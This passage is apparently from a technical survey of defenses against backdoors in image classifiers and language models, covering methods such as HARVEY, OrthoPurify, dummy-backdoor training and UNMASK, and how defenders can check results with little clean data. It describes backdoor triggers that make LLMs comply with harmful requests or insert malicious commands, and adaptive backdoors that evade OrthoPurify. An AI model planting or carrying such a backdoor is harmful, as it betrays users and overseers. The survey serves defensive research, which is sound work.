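Suppose the teacher gives an image scores of 4.0 for frog and 1.0 for airplane. The student gives it 3.5 and 1.5, which change to 2.5 and 3.0 once the patch is added. The first term is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second is 0.1 × (1.0 + 1.5) = 0.25, so the loss is 1.25. The loss is zero only if the student matches the teacher on the plain image and gives the same scores with the patch.

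In each round, the student trains on three batches, and then each generator takes one step to increase its part of the loss. As the student learns to agree with the teacher on some images, the image generator moves on to others. The patch generator keeps searching for the patches the student is currently most sensitive to. The procedure took about six hours on one graphics card.

The patches are essential. When Yan and colleagues distilled without them, the student model often inherited the backdoor, and the attack success rate averaged about 50% and reached 98%.

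With the patches, DHBE lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 87.31% to 1.59% across three attacks with three trigger sizes each, while accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.27%. In the same test, NAD had 2,000 clean images and left a 3.60% ASR at 90.62% accuracy. DHBE lost more accuracy on harder tasks. On Mini-ImageNet, it lost 2.0 percentage points with a 3 × 3 trigger and 4.2 points with a 5 × 5 trigger.

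Yan and colleagues also pasted several copies of the trigger onto each image to see whether a weakened backdoor would start working again. With nine copies, the average ASR of BadNets rose from 3.57% to 62.24% in models treated with NAD, but only from 0.05% to 1.20% in models treated with DHBE. A low ASR with the original trigger therefore does not prove that a defense has removed the backdoor completely.

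DHBE assumes that a trigger changes an image much less than turning it into another class would. Yan and colleagues measured this by adding up the changes to all color values, each scaled from zero to one. The two closest CIFAR-10 classes, cats and dogs, are about 283 apart. The assumption holds for a 5 × 5 patch, which changes an image by at most 75.

The assumption that a trigger changes an image less than a change of class does is not clearly true for a faint picture laid over the whole image. At 10% opacity, such a trigger can change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 307 in L1 distance (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), more than the distance between cats and dogs. DHBE's generator produces only small patches, so it does not search for triggers that cover or warp the whole image. Yan and colleagues tested DHBE on patch triggers, and their results do not show that it works against Blended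 or WaNet.

### With the poisoned training set: learning the backdoor on purpose

META-SIFT searches a poisoned training set for clean examples. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, argue that finding the poisoned ones is easier. Their method, HARVEY, assumes that a network learns poisoned examples more easily than clean ones because a single trigger predicts all their labels. It trains a model to have a strong backdoor, then uses that model to detect poisoned examples.

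HARVEY scores each training example with the reverse cross-entropy loss, which for an example with label y simplifies to

loss = C × (1 − p(y))

Here p(y) is the probability the model gives to that label, and C is a constant of about 11.5. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff in advance. This loss always lies between zero and C, so HARVEY splits the data at C/2, where the model gives the label a probability of 50%. (The paper's stated cutoff of 4.61 does not match its other settings, which give 5.76.)

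The method has four stages:

1. It trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs and marks the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. It trains a new model over 20 rounds. In each round, the model learns suspect examples and unlearns the rest, and HARVEY then splits the data again. The half of the suspects with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round.
3. It uses the model from the first round to recover clean examples from the final suspect set.
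4. It trains a normal classifier on all the examples that it now considers clean.

The third stage is necessary because the last model has lost almost all of its ability to do the normal task and is biased toward the target class, so its loss is low on many clean images of that class. The first model can still do the normal task to some extent, so it can separate these clean images from the poisoned ones. The table shows how this might work for three images, with made-up probabilities.

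| Training image | Label | Loss under the last model | Loss under the first model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with a patch | Airplane | 0.12 (99% probability) | 0.23 (98%) | Removed |
| Ordinary airplane | Airplane | 2.30 (80%) | 9.21 (20%) | Recovered |
| Ordinary truck | Truck | 11.28 (2%) | Not needed | Kept |

Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. It reduced every attack success rate (ASR) to 1.22% or less and never lowered accuracy by more than 0.73 points. At most 0.17% of the data it kept was poisoned. Four other defenses that need no clean data each left at least one attack with an ASR above 55%. Only 56% to 75% of the images HARVEY discarded were poisoned, but the 50,000-image dataset was large enough that losing the clean ones had little effect on accuracy.

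HARVEY can handle heavier poisoning within a class than META-SIFT, which needs most of each class to be clean. One of the six CIFAR-10 attacks was a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class, and HARVEY lowered its ASR to 0.49%. On Tiny ImageNet, the same attack poisoned the entire target class, and HARVEY lowered its ASR to 0.00%. The second result is less impressive than it looks because HARVEY removed about 99% of the class. The final model had almost no examples of that class to learn from, so it would rarely predict it for any image.

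If the training set contains no poison, HARVEY lowers accuracy only slightly. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.79% with HARVEY and 93.87% with ordinary training. HARVEY took 0.95 hours, and ordinary training took 0.52 hours.

An attacker could try to break HARVEY's assumption by planting something even easier to learn than the backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this by filling part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image. HARVEY discarded more clean data as a result, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but no attack succeeded more than 2.57% of the time. An attack that made poisoned examples as hard to learn as clean ones would challenge HARVEY more directly, because their loss would no longer stand out.

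### With the poisoned training set: testing stability

Mellivora Capensis, a method by Pu and colleagues, also trains a strongly backdoored model, but it starts from how stable predictions are under noise. It covers a random patch of each training image with noise designed to change the model's prediction. Pu and colleagues found that predictions for poisoned images tend to be more stable, probably because the patch usually leaves enough of the trigger intact.

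The method measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. Suppose the model's probability for "airplane" on a triggered frog drops from 99% to 97%, while its probability for "frog" on an ordinary frog drops from 95% to 40%. If all the remaining probability goes to one other class, the divergence is about 0.01 for the triggered image and 0.70 for the ordinary one.

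The two groups overlap, so the method first picks only the images whose predictions change most, because these images are very likely clean. The model unlearns them and continues training on the rest, and the cycle repeats with more images each time. Eventually the model recognizes little except the trigger. Images that it misclassifies count as clean, and the defender trains a new classifier on them. The defender can then use that classifier to relabel the discarded images and add them back to the training set.

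Pu and colleagues poisoned 5% of each dataset. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of five attacks from 88.36% to 0.53%, while accuracy fell from 87.12% to 85.14%. It also reduced the ASR to 0.00% for three attacks that make poisoned examples harder to tell apart from clean ones, for instance by giving some triggered images their correct labels. Relabeling raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points across all eight attacks.

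Accuracy dropped much more on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with only 9,469 training images. The defense reduced the ASR to 0.00%, but accuracy fell from 94.14% to 70.20%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so little data loses accuracy even when a defense removes only a small part of that data. This cannot be the full explanation, because fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images discards no training data and still lowered accuracy to 68.09% in the same test.

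The stability assumption also has limited mathematical support. Pu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that predictions for poisoned images are stable when there are nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones. They saw the same pattern in experiments with a 5% poisoning rate, but their proof does not cover that case.

Whether poisoned images are stable also depends on the kind of change. DBR, one of the defenses in the comparison, looks for poisoned images on the basis that they are more sensitive to rotation and similar transformations. The two findings are compatible because rotating an image distorts the trigger, while a random patch often misses it. An attacker who used a fragile trigger that covers the whole image might weaken the signal that Mellivora Capensis relies on.

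### With incoming inputs: repairing the model during use

Once a model is in use, the attacker has to send triggered images to exploit the backdoor, and these images can help the defender find it. Guan, Liang and He (2024), in *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, repair a model using 100 incoming images, some clean and some triggered. The images have no labels, so the method uses the suspect model's own predictions as labels.

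To detect triggered images, the defender takes one image at a time and temporarily prunes neurons that it strongly activates and that have low estimated importance in the batch as a whole. The prediction change score is the share of the batch whose predicted class changes as a result:

score = number of changed predictions / number of images

If an image carries the trigger, pruning the neurons it activates most tends to disable the backdoor, which also changes the predictions for other triggered images. In a batch of 100 images, 20 of them triggered, pruning for a clean image might change five predictions, for a score of 0.05. Pruning for a triggered image might change those five and the predictions for 18 of the triggered images, for a score of 0.23.

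The defender then estimates two Shapley values for each neuron, one for its contribution to the attack on the detected images and one for its contribution to normal predictions on the whole batch. The method permanently prunes neurons that contribute to the attack but contribute little to normal predictions. Using both values makes it more tolerant of detection errors, since a few clean images among those detected should not lead it to prune neurons that are important for normal predictions. Shapley Pruning, the earlier method that uses one clean image per class, also has a data-free version.

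On CIFAR-10, the average ASR of seven attacks fell from 88.18% to 2.32% on a ResNet-18 variant, while accuracy fell from 92.31% to 89.67%. On VGG-19, the ASR fell from 85.40% to 2.64% and accuracy from 89.88% to 87.57%. Repair on VGG-19 depended heavily on the detector. When Guan, Liang and He replaced theirs with an earlier one, TeCo, the average ASR after repair was 65.59%.

Instead of using clean data, the repair assumes that the attacker will send enough triggered images before doing serious harm. If only 1% of inputs carry the trigger, a batch of 100 contains one triggered image on average, and often none. For this case, Guan, Liang and He pool 20 batches and combine both detectors. The repair cannot help against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, because the defender has nothing to learn from until the attack has begun.

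### With incoming inputs: cleaning every image

Some defenders cannot change the model or see its weights, for example because they use it through an online service. They can still alter each image before the model receives it. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without knowing which images carry a trigger.

A separate model first describes the image with tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed numerical summary. SemPurify then disrupts the trigger by blurring the image or applying a similar transformation. Finally, an image generator restores the lost detail, guided by the altered image, the tags and the summary. The table shows averages over five attacks.

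| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 1.19% | 89.55% | 86.29% | 85.00% |
| GTSRB | 99.78% | 2.35% | 98.10% | 90.81% | 85.76% |
| Imagenette | 89.92% | 3.18% | 86.04% | 83.71% | 82.57% |

After cleaning, robust accuracy was at most about five points below clean accuracy. Clean accuracy fell most on traffic signs (GTSRB), where the WaNet model dropped from 98.13% to 81.64%. Tags that describe everyday scenes probably help little in telling 43 types of sign apart.

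Preserving more of the original image during restoration can also preserve more of the trigger. Yu and colleagues tested this on Imagenette with a faint cartoon elephant as the trigger. With only the tags as a guide, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.31%, but clean accuracy was only 56.78%. Adding the numerical summary raised accuracy to 79.36% and the ASR to 6.11%.

SemPurify does not need trusted examples, but the defender has to assume that nobody has tampered with its tagging model or image generator. The method also assumes that the trigger is not part of what the image shows. If the trigger is a real object, such as the glasses in an earlier face-recognition test, the tagging model may describe it and the generator may restore it.

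The backdoor stays in the classifier, so the defender has to clean every input for as long as the model is in use. Cleaning took 0.51 seconds per image on a data-center graphics card. At that rate, a million images would take about 142 hours.

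## How much clean data do defenses for language models need?

One defense for models that process images and text has removed backdoors with as few as eight clean examples. Another, for text classifiers, did about as well with 40 as with 100. Two defenses for models that generate only text used several hundred, and neither was tested with a different number, so it is unclear how well they would work with fewer. The counts also measure different things, since a clean example can be a prompt alone, a prompt with a trusted response, or a sentence with a class label.

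### What changes from image classifiers

A defender can easily get prompts by writing them or taking them from public collections such as Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers. Trusted responses take more work because someone has to write or check each one, and checking a page of code takes longer than checking an image label. If another model writes the responses, the defender has to trust that model too.

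A model that generates text also has no fixed list of target classes. On CIFAR-10, a defender can consider each of the ten classes as the possible target. A language model's backdoor might make it insult the user, add a malicious command to its code, or give wrong answers to math problems. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* describes the possible targets as essentially unbounded and notes that existing removal methods typically assume a specific one. The trigger can be a word, a writing style such as the Bible's, or a sentence structure. For these models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behavior, which researchers detect with a keyword search or another language model.

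Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, even when the clean fine-tuning data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The defender is better off in one respect, because developers often fine-tune a public pretrained model. The defender may then be able to compare the suspect model with the original weights, or combine it with other models that started from the same weights.

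### Choosing between recombined models

Text classifiers still have a list of classes. One defense for them uses clean data only to choose between two or more finished models. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) build a new classifier from parts of several suspect ones. They assume that a backdoor is a shortcut running through several parts of a network, and that different backdoored models rarely have the shortcut in the same place, so mixing parts from different models should break each shortcut.

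A network with two linear layers shows the idea. Let W₁ and W₂ be the pretrained weights, so that the network computes W₂W₁x for an input x. Training a backdoor into model A changes the two layers by ΔW₁ᴬ and ΔW₂ᴬ. Ignoring a small term, this adds

W₂ΔW₁ᴬ + ΔW₂ᴬW₁

to the network. A model that takes its first layer from A and its second from B has W₂ΔW₁ᴬ + ΔW₂ᴮW₁ instead, which is one half of each backdoor.

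Li, Arora and colleagues prove that switching layers between two backdoored models moves the output at least as far from the two originals, in total, as averaging their weights does. The proof is essentially the triangle inequality. If a and b are the output differences caused by the first and second layers, the total distance is ‖a‖ + ‖b‖ for a switched model and ‖a + b‖ for the average. Both possible switched models have the same total, so the proof can't be used to choose between them. A greater distance from two backdoored models also doesn't prove that the new model has no backdoor.

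For larger networks, a search program decides which model supplies each part. RoBERTa-large has 144 parts to assign, six in each of its 24 layers. The program penalizes plans in which connected parts come from the same model. It uses no data and takes 2.6 hours on one processor. The defender can reuse the plan for any model with the same architecture.

With two suspect models, a plan gives two candidates because either model can play either role. The defender uses clean examples to choose between them. For each class, the defender adjusts a random input until a model assigns it to that class, then compares the model's internal features for that input with its features for clean examples of other classes. The class with the largest difference is the suspected target. The defender keeps the candidate whose features for clean examples are furthest from those of the suspected target.

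Li, Arora and colleagues tested this choice on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The defender had either 50 or 20 clean examples per class (100 or 40 in total). The table shows the average ASR over three pairs of backdoored models.

| Architecture | Averaging the weights | Switching, 50 per class | Switching, 20 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 46.9% | 32.2% | 32.6% |
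| BERT-large | 56.8% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 47.2% | 38.5% | 37.2% |

Using fewer examples made almost no difference. The attack success rate stayed the same in five of the nine tests, rose in two, and fell in two. Clean accuracy was between 93% and 96.3% in all nine.

The method needs little clean data partly because the data has only a small effect on the result. Across six pairs of RoBERTa models, the chosen candidates had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 32.4%, compared with 41.9% for the rejected ones. Choosing at random would have given about 37%, so the clean examples lowered the ASR by about five percentage points.

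The remaining ASR is still high. On a model without a backdoor, the same triggers produced the attacker's label 2% to 17% of the time. Module switching did better when one of the two models was clean, lowering the ASR of a rare-word trigger to 12.2%. It also did better when the defender had three backdoored models, with average ASRs between 8.7% and 18.1%.

These tests also used a high poisoning rate, with 20% of the training data altered. At a 1% rate, module switching lost its advantage over weight averaging, with an average ASR over three pairs of 46.4% compared with 45.4%. Choosing between candidates also requires checking each class in turn, which is impossible for a model that writes free text.

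### Comparing the model with its public starting point

When there are no classes to check, a defender can look for the backdoor in the difference between the suspect model and the public model it was built from. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images or answer questions about them. In these models, an image encoder passes its output through a small adapter to a language model. Developers often fine-tune only the adapter, so the backdoor is in the adapter in most of the paper's tests.

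The defense, OrthoPurify, works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the public adapter weights from the suspect ones. The result, ΔW, is everything that fine-tuning changed.
2. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the public adapter on a few clean examples for eight steps and calculates the same difference for that copy.
3. It finds the ten main directions of each difference with singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in a matrix by how much of the change they account for. It then measures the angles between the two sets.
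4. It removes every direction of the suspect change that is more than 50° from the clean one.

If the columns of D are the directions to remove, the repaired weights are

W_repaired = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

Suppose one row of ΔW is (3, 2) and the only suspicious direction is (0, 1). The formula subtracts (0, 2) and leaves (3, 0). This keeps the part of the change that matches ordinary fine-tuning.

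In six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, most directions were within 30° of the clean ones, while one was more than 70° away. Removing the outlying directions reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Keeping only those directions also gave a low rate, so the backdoor also depends on the changes that fine-tuning makes for the normal task.

OrthoPurify can work with few examples because the briefly trained copy only has to show which way ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights, so it does not have to be a good model. With eight examples per step, two steps were enough to identify nearly the same suspicious directions as a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97.

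With 64 clean examples, OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of examples for four attacks on image captioning, and the ASR was still 0% with eight. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left the ASR above 83% for five of the six captioning attacks on LLaVA. Fine-Pruning with 1,000 examples left ASRs ranging from 0.59% to 86.91%.

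The defender needs more than the eight examples, however. When OrthoPurify compared only three directions instead of ten, several attacks kept a high ASR. Yang, Zhou and colleagues recommend using as many directions as possible without harming performance on clean data, and checking that performance requires a separate set of held-out examples.

The angle cutoff may need the same check. An attacker who knew about OrthoPurify could train a backdoor that stayed closer to the directions of ordinary fine-tuning, and such backdoors still worked at least 91% of the time after repair with a 50° cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 20° brought the ASR to 0%, but defenders who do this have to watch for damage to normal behavior.

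The clean examples do not have to come from the attacker's dataset. In the next test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used four kinds of clean data to repair suspect models that had learned to caption photographs from COCO, a public collection. The table shows caption quality on clean images, measured by CIDEr, a score based on overlap with human captions. TrojVLM is an attack that inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

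| Clean data for the repair | BadNets | TrojVLM |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 121.48 | 107.66 |
| COCO images and captions | 125.85 | 130.08 |
| Captioned photographs from another collection | 111.80 | 122.37 |
| COCO images with much shorter captions | 112.03 | 121.21 |
| Questions about images, with answers of one to three words | 119.29 | 108.63 |

The ASR was 0% in all eight repairs. Mismatched data only affected caption quality, much as images from other sources mainly lowered accuracy in the earlier tests on classifiers. Caption scores were 7 to 14 points lower than with matching data for BadNets and 8 to 21 points lower for TrojVLM, probably because the mismatched copy moves in somewhat different directions, so OrthoPurify treats some useful changes as suspicious. Yang, Zhou and colleagues did not test the two difficulties together, using only a handful of mismatched examples.

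OrthoPurify also removed a BadNets backdoor from an image classifier, a CLIP model trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The ASR fell from 95.29% to 0%, while accuracy went from 70.70% to 70.90%. If this test used the default of 64 examples, most classes had no clean image. Unlike many of the image defenses in earlier sections, OrthoPurify required the public weights that the attacker had started from.

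### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

A defender who lacks the original weights can try to guess the attacker's goal. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with the same goal and a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. This dummy backdoor shares enough of the model's internal mechanisms with the unknown one that removing it weakens both.

They measured this overlap by comparing the model's activity on the same prompts with and without each trigger. For trigger t, the average change in one layer is

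c(t) = average over prompts x of (h(x with t) − h(x))

where h is the layer's activity. If two triggers change the activity in the same direction, the cosine similarity between their values of c is 1. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the similarity in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type. Between a word and a writing style, or a word and a sentence structure, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

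For a model that someone else has trained, the defense against such a backdoor uses three sets of 200 examples:

- Harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, with harmful responses, plant the dummy backdoor.
- Harmful requests with refusals, used in the same stage, keep the model from becoming less safe in general.
- Harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, with refusals, then remove the dummy backdoor.

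Refusals are easy to write because they can be short and similar to one another. The 200 harmful responses are a more unusual requirement, because the defender has to obtain the kind of text that the model should never produce. Both training stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

Iwahana and colleagues compared the method with several others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. CROW trains a model to keep its internal activity consistent from one layer to the next, even when the input changes slightly. BEEAR searches for a change in internal activity that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Each table cell shows the ASR followed by a helpfulness score out of ten.

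| Defense | Word trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84% / 5.30 | 92.93% / 5.21 | 77.78% / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58% / 5.40 | 87.88% / 5.44 | 24.24% / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76% / 5.16 | 90.91% / 5.31 | 76.77% / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08% / 1.59 | 58.59% / 4.74 | 16.16% / 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01% / 5.44 | 7.07% / 5.42 | 2.02% / 5.19 |

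The dummy trigger in these tests was a word, but the method also worked against backdoors triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. Across three model families, the ASR after repair never exceeded 7.07%, or seven of the 99 test prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct's helpfulness scores fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

The weak results for CROW come from a single configuration that Iwahana and colleagues did not tune, so they may understate how well it can work. They also did not vary the amount of clean data within either task for any method in the comparison, including their own. They used 250 examples per set for a backdoor that adds an insult to the response, and about 750 for one that causes wrong answers to math problems. Because the size changed along with the task, these results do not show how well the defenses would work with less clean data.

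Guessing the wrong purpose weakens the defense far more than any difference between those set sizes. When the dummy backdoor produced insults but the unknown one produced harmful responses, the ASR fell only from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen. On Mistral it rose slightly, from 82.83% to 83.84%. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who does not know the attacker's purpose could plant several dummy backdoors, each with its own examples, but they have not tested this.

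### Distilling from the model's own answers

A defender who can find the trigger does not need to guess the attacker's purpose or collect trusted responses. The backdoored model already answers normally when the trigger is absent, so the defender can use those answers as examples of how it should respond when the trigger is present. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a defense called UNMASK.

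Most language models generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model instead starts with an answer that is all blanks and fills them in over several steps, predicting all the remaining blanks at each step. It can also fill in masked words in the prompt, and UNMASK uses this ability to find triggers.

UNMASK hides each word or word fragment of a prompt in turn and calculates

suspicion = influence × m / (m + c)

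Influence measures how much the predicted answer changes when the word is hidden. The model assigns the hidden word probability c given the rest of the prompt, and probability m when the whole prompt is hidden. The fraction is close to 1 if the surrounding words make the hidden word less likely, as one would expect of a trigger unrelated to the request.

Suppose the trigger "sudo" appears in a request for a recipe, with m = 0.002, c = 0.0005 and an influence of 4. The fraction m/(m + c) is 0.8, and multiplying it by the influence gives a suspicion of 3.2. The word "recipe" might have an influence of 1.5, with m = 0.001 and c = 0.099. It also affects the answer, but it fits the prompt, so its suspicion is only 0.015.

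UNMASK sets its cutoff for suspicion at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts, so that about 5% of clean prompts exceed it by accident. On models without a backdoor, between 5.2% and 7.6% did. Wang and colleagues did not try fewer prompts, but a calculation suggests that this step could work with ten. The cutoff would then be the highest of the ten scores, and a new clean prompt would exceed it on average one time in 11, or about 9%. The actual rate would vary more between sets of ten than between sets of 50.

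After finding the trigger, the defender freezes one copy of the backdoored model as the teacher and trains another as the student. For each clean prompt x, with xᵗ as the same prompt plus the trigger, the student minimizes

loss = Σⱼ KL(Tⱼ(x) ‖ Sⱼ(xᵗ)) + β × Σⱼ KL(Tⱼ(x) ‖ Sⱼ(x))

Here Tⱼ and Sⱼ are the teacher's and student's predictions for position j of a fully blank answer, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β is 1. The first sum trains the student to respond to a triggered prompt as the teacher responds to the same prompt without the trigger. The second keeps the student's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

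Suppose that at one position the teacher gives a harmless word a 99% probability and the first word of a malicious command 1%. With the trigger present, the student initially gives them 2% and 98%, so the divergence is about 3.8. If training brings the student to 95% and 5%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The second sum starts at zero because the student is still identical to the teacher.

The loss doesn't use correct answers, so the defender needs only prompts. Wang and colleagues used 512 from Alpaca, in addition to the 50 for the cutoff. NAD needs clean data to make a better teacher, but UNMASK can use the backdoored model unchanged as its teacher, because the teacher's input never contains the trigger. Once the defender knows the trigger, they can remove it from a collection of prompts with a text search.

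Across 40 backdoored models, the average ASR fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the answers to clean prompts on a scale from one to five, and the average rating went from 3.57 to 3.56. The highest remaining ASR was 5%, for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues never varied the number of prompts used for distillation, so it is unknown whether 50 would work as well as 512.

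UNMASK mainly requires a triggered prompt rather than clean data. It finds the trigger in prompts that users send, so the repair cannot begin until someone has tried to use the backdoor. It also examines one word or fragment at a time, which suits the fixed words and symbols in the main tests. With one three-word phrase as the trigger, it caught between 61% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the attacker's goal. A writing-style trigger has no single word to find, and Wang and colleagues did not test one.

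The teacher must also behave normally on the clean prompts. Most of the tested models produced the attacker's output on at most 4% of prompts without the trigger. The exception was a model that complied with 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model rather than the backdoor. Normal behavior is harder to guarantee if the trigger is a common word. UNMASK detected triggers such as "given", which appears in 23% of ordinary coding requests, but the tests with common words covered only detection, not the repair. In Lee and colleagues' image experiments, backdoors tied to common patterns survived distillation on clean data, which is a reason to test the repair on common words too.

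## With few clean examples, how can a defender tell that the defense worked?

A defender with few clean examples usually can't tell whether the defense worked. A researcher who tests a defense on CIFAR-10 knows the trigger and can paste it onto the 9,000 test images outside the target class, then measure the attack success rate (ASR), which is the fraction of those images that the repaired model assigns to the target class. A defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure ASR directly, and a few dozen clean images give only a rough estimate of clean accuracy.

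A defender can also learn little about the ASR from clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues ran a defense called BadExpert on CIFAR-100 models with between 0% and 20% of the training data poisoned. Average clean accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, while the average ASR rose from 0.7% with no poison to 98.7% with 20% poisoned.

### How precise is accuracy on a small test set?

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n randomly chosen test images will fall within this margin of p about 95% of the time:

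margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table shows the margin for a model that is 85% accurate.

| Test images | Margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 22 points |
| 50 | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 7.0 points |
| 500 | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 1.0 point |

The formula is imprecise for ten images, but an exact calculation is no more encouraging. With one clean image per class, Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM) lowered average accuracy from about 88% to 75%. A model that is 75% accurate has a 24% chance of classifying at least nine of ten test images correctly, so the defender could easily miss the drop.

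Testing the original and repaired models on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy, because the two models agree on most of them. Suppose the repair changes 5% of the predictions from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 85% to 82%. With 500 shared images, the margin of error on that three-point loss is about 2.3 points, compared with 4.6 if the defender tests each model on a separate set of 500. With 50 shared images, the margin is 7.3 points, more than twice the loss.

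Unlabeled images can also help limit the uncertainty about how much accuracy the repair cost the model. If the original and repaired models disagree on 4% of a set of images, their accuracies on that set cannot differ by more than four points, whatever the correct labels are. The images have to resemble the model's normal inputs. If some carry the trigger, a successful repair will change the predictions for those images and make the damage look larger than it is.

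### Testing with a reconstructed trigger

A defender could reconstruct a trigger and measure how often it still works after the repair, but this is informative only if the reconstruction resembles the real trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how reconstruction can go wrong in a language model that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the phrase "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 words and word fragments by how strongly they pushed negative reviews toward the "positive" label. Words with positive associations, such as "Effective" and "adept", came first, and "seriously" was 830th. A defender who tested a repair with the top-ranked words would mostly have measured the model's normal response to praise. When the researchers penalized words that resembled the target class's ordinary features, "seriously" rose to second place.

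Even with the right trigger, ten images are too few for a reliable test. If the trigger fails on all ten, the true ASR could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If it fails on all 50 of 50 images, the limit is about 6%. The defender can use unlabeled images for this test if few of them belong to the target class.

### Why the repair images cannot also be the test images

Testing the model on the same images used to repair it would give too high a score. If the defender has 50 images and holds out half for testing, the margin of error on an 85% accuracy grows to 14 points, and only 25 images are left for the defense.

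Clean images taken from the training data are unsuitable for testing, even if the defender doesn't use them in the repair, because the model has already learned them. In one of the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning began. The same type of network, trained on clean data, classifies about 94% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly.

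Cross-validation makes better use of a small set by repeating the repair several times, holding out different images each time, and averaging the scores. With 50 images, five per class, a defender could hold out one image per class in each of five rounds. Every image then serves as a test image once, but the average describes repairs made with 40 images instead of the final repair made with 50. With only one image per class, holding out an image leaves the repair with no example of that class.

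### Choosing settings without seeing the attack

Most defenses have settings that trade clean accuracy against the ASR. A researcher can try several values and measure both, but a defender can measure only the accuracy.

Li and colleagues set β, the distillation weight in Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), separately for each attack, so their results show how well NAD works when it is tuned to the attack. They used twice the weight for a full-strength patch in the center of the image as for fainter versions of the same patch. Wu and colleagues found no good middle value against the Blended attack, because strong distillation badly damaged accuracy and weaker distillation left the backdoor working.

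Li and colleagues propose that defenders raise β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. They argue that this rule reliably finds the best value because a larger β always makes the model more robust, as it did in their tests.

The rule needs a held-out set large enough to show when accuracy has crossed the threshold. Suppose the defender requires at least 80% accuracy and has 50 test images. A model whose true accuracy is 83% would fail the check 22% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 77% would pass it 38% of the time. The defender repeats this check for every value of β, which makes at least one wrong result more likely. They then need a separate set of images for an unbiased estimate of the final accuracy, because they used the first set to choose β.

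The rule has another weakness, which a larger test set would not fix. It selects the most distillation possible without losing too much accuracy, but that may not be enough to remove the backdoor. In tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues, NAD failed to remove the DFST backdoor even when accuracy fell by 30 points. A defender following the rule would probably have stopped much earlier and left the backdoor intact.

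AWM's published results also depend on information that a defender with ten images lacks. Chai and Chen studied its settings with 500 clean images, plotting the ASR alongside accuracy, and measured each repair on 5,000 further images. Someone with ten images can copy the recommended settings but cannot check whether they suit a different model. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey and evaluation of defenses, settings that work consistently across architectures are difficult to find, partly because AWM's penalty on the masks does not account for how many masks the network has.

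A defender can avoid tuning a defense to a known attack by using its default settings, as Abad and colleagues did for every defense they tested. They found that most papers chose settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for unfamiliar situations. They acknowledge that the defaults probably made several defenses perform worse than they could have. The ASR against most defenses varied widely between datasets. It was nearly constant for three defenses, but two of them reduced accuracy to almost zero on ImageNet-1K, and the third failed to run there.

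A defender can also practice on a known backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues plant one in a copy of the suspect model and use it to choose their detector's settings, so they do not need a collection of other models known to be clean or poisoned. A defender could also test a repair method by planting a backdoor and measuring its ASR after the repair. But a method that removes one backdoor may not remove another. NAD reduced BadNets' ASR to 1.44% in the same set of tests in which it failed against DFST, so a test with a simple patch would have been falsely reassuring.

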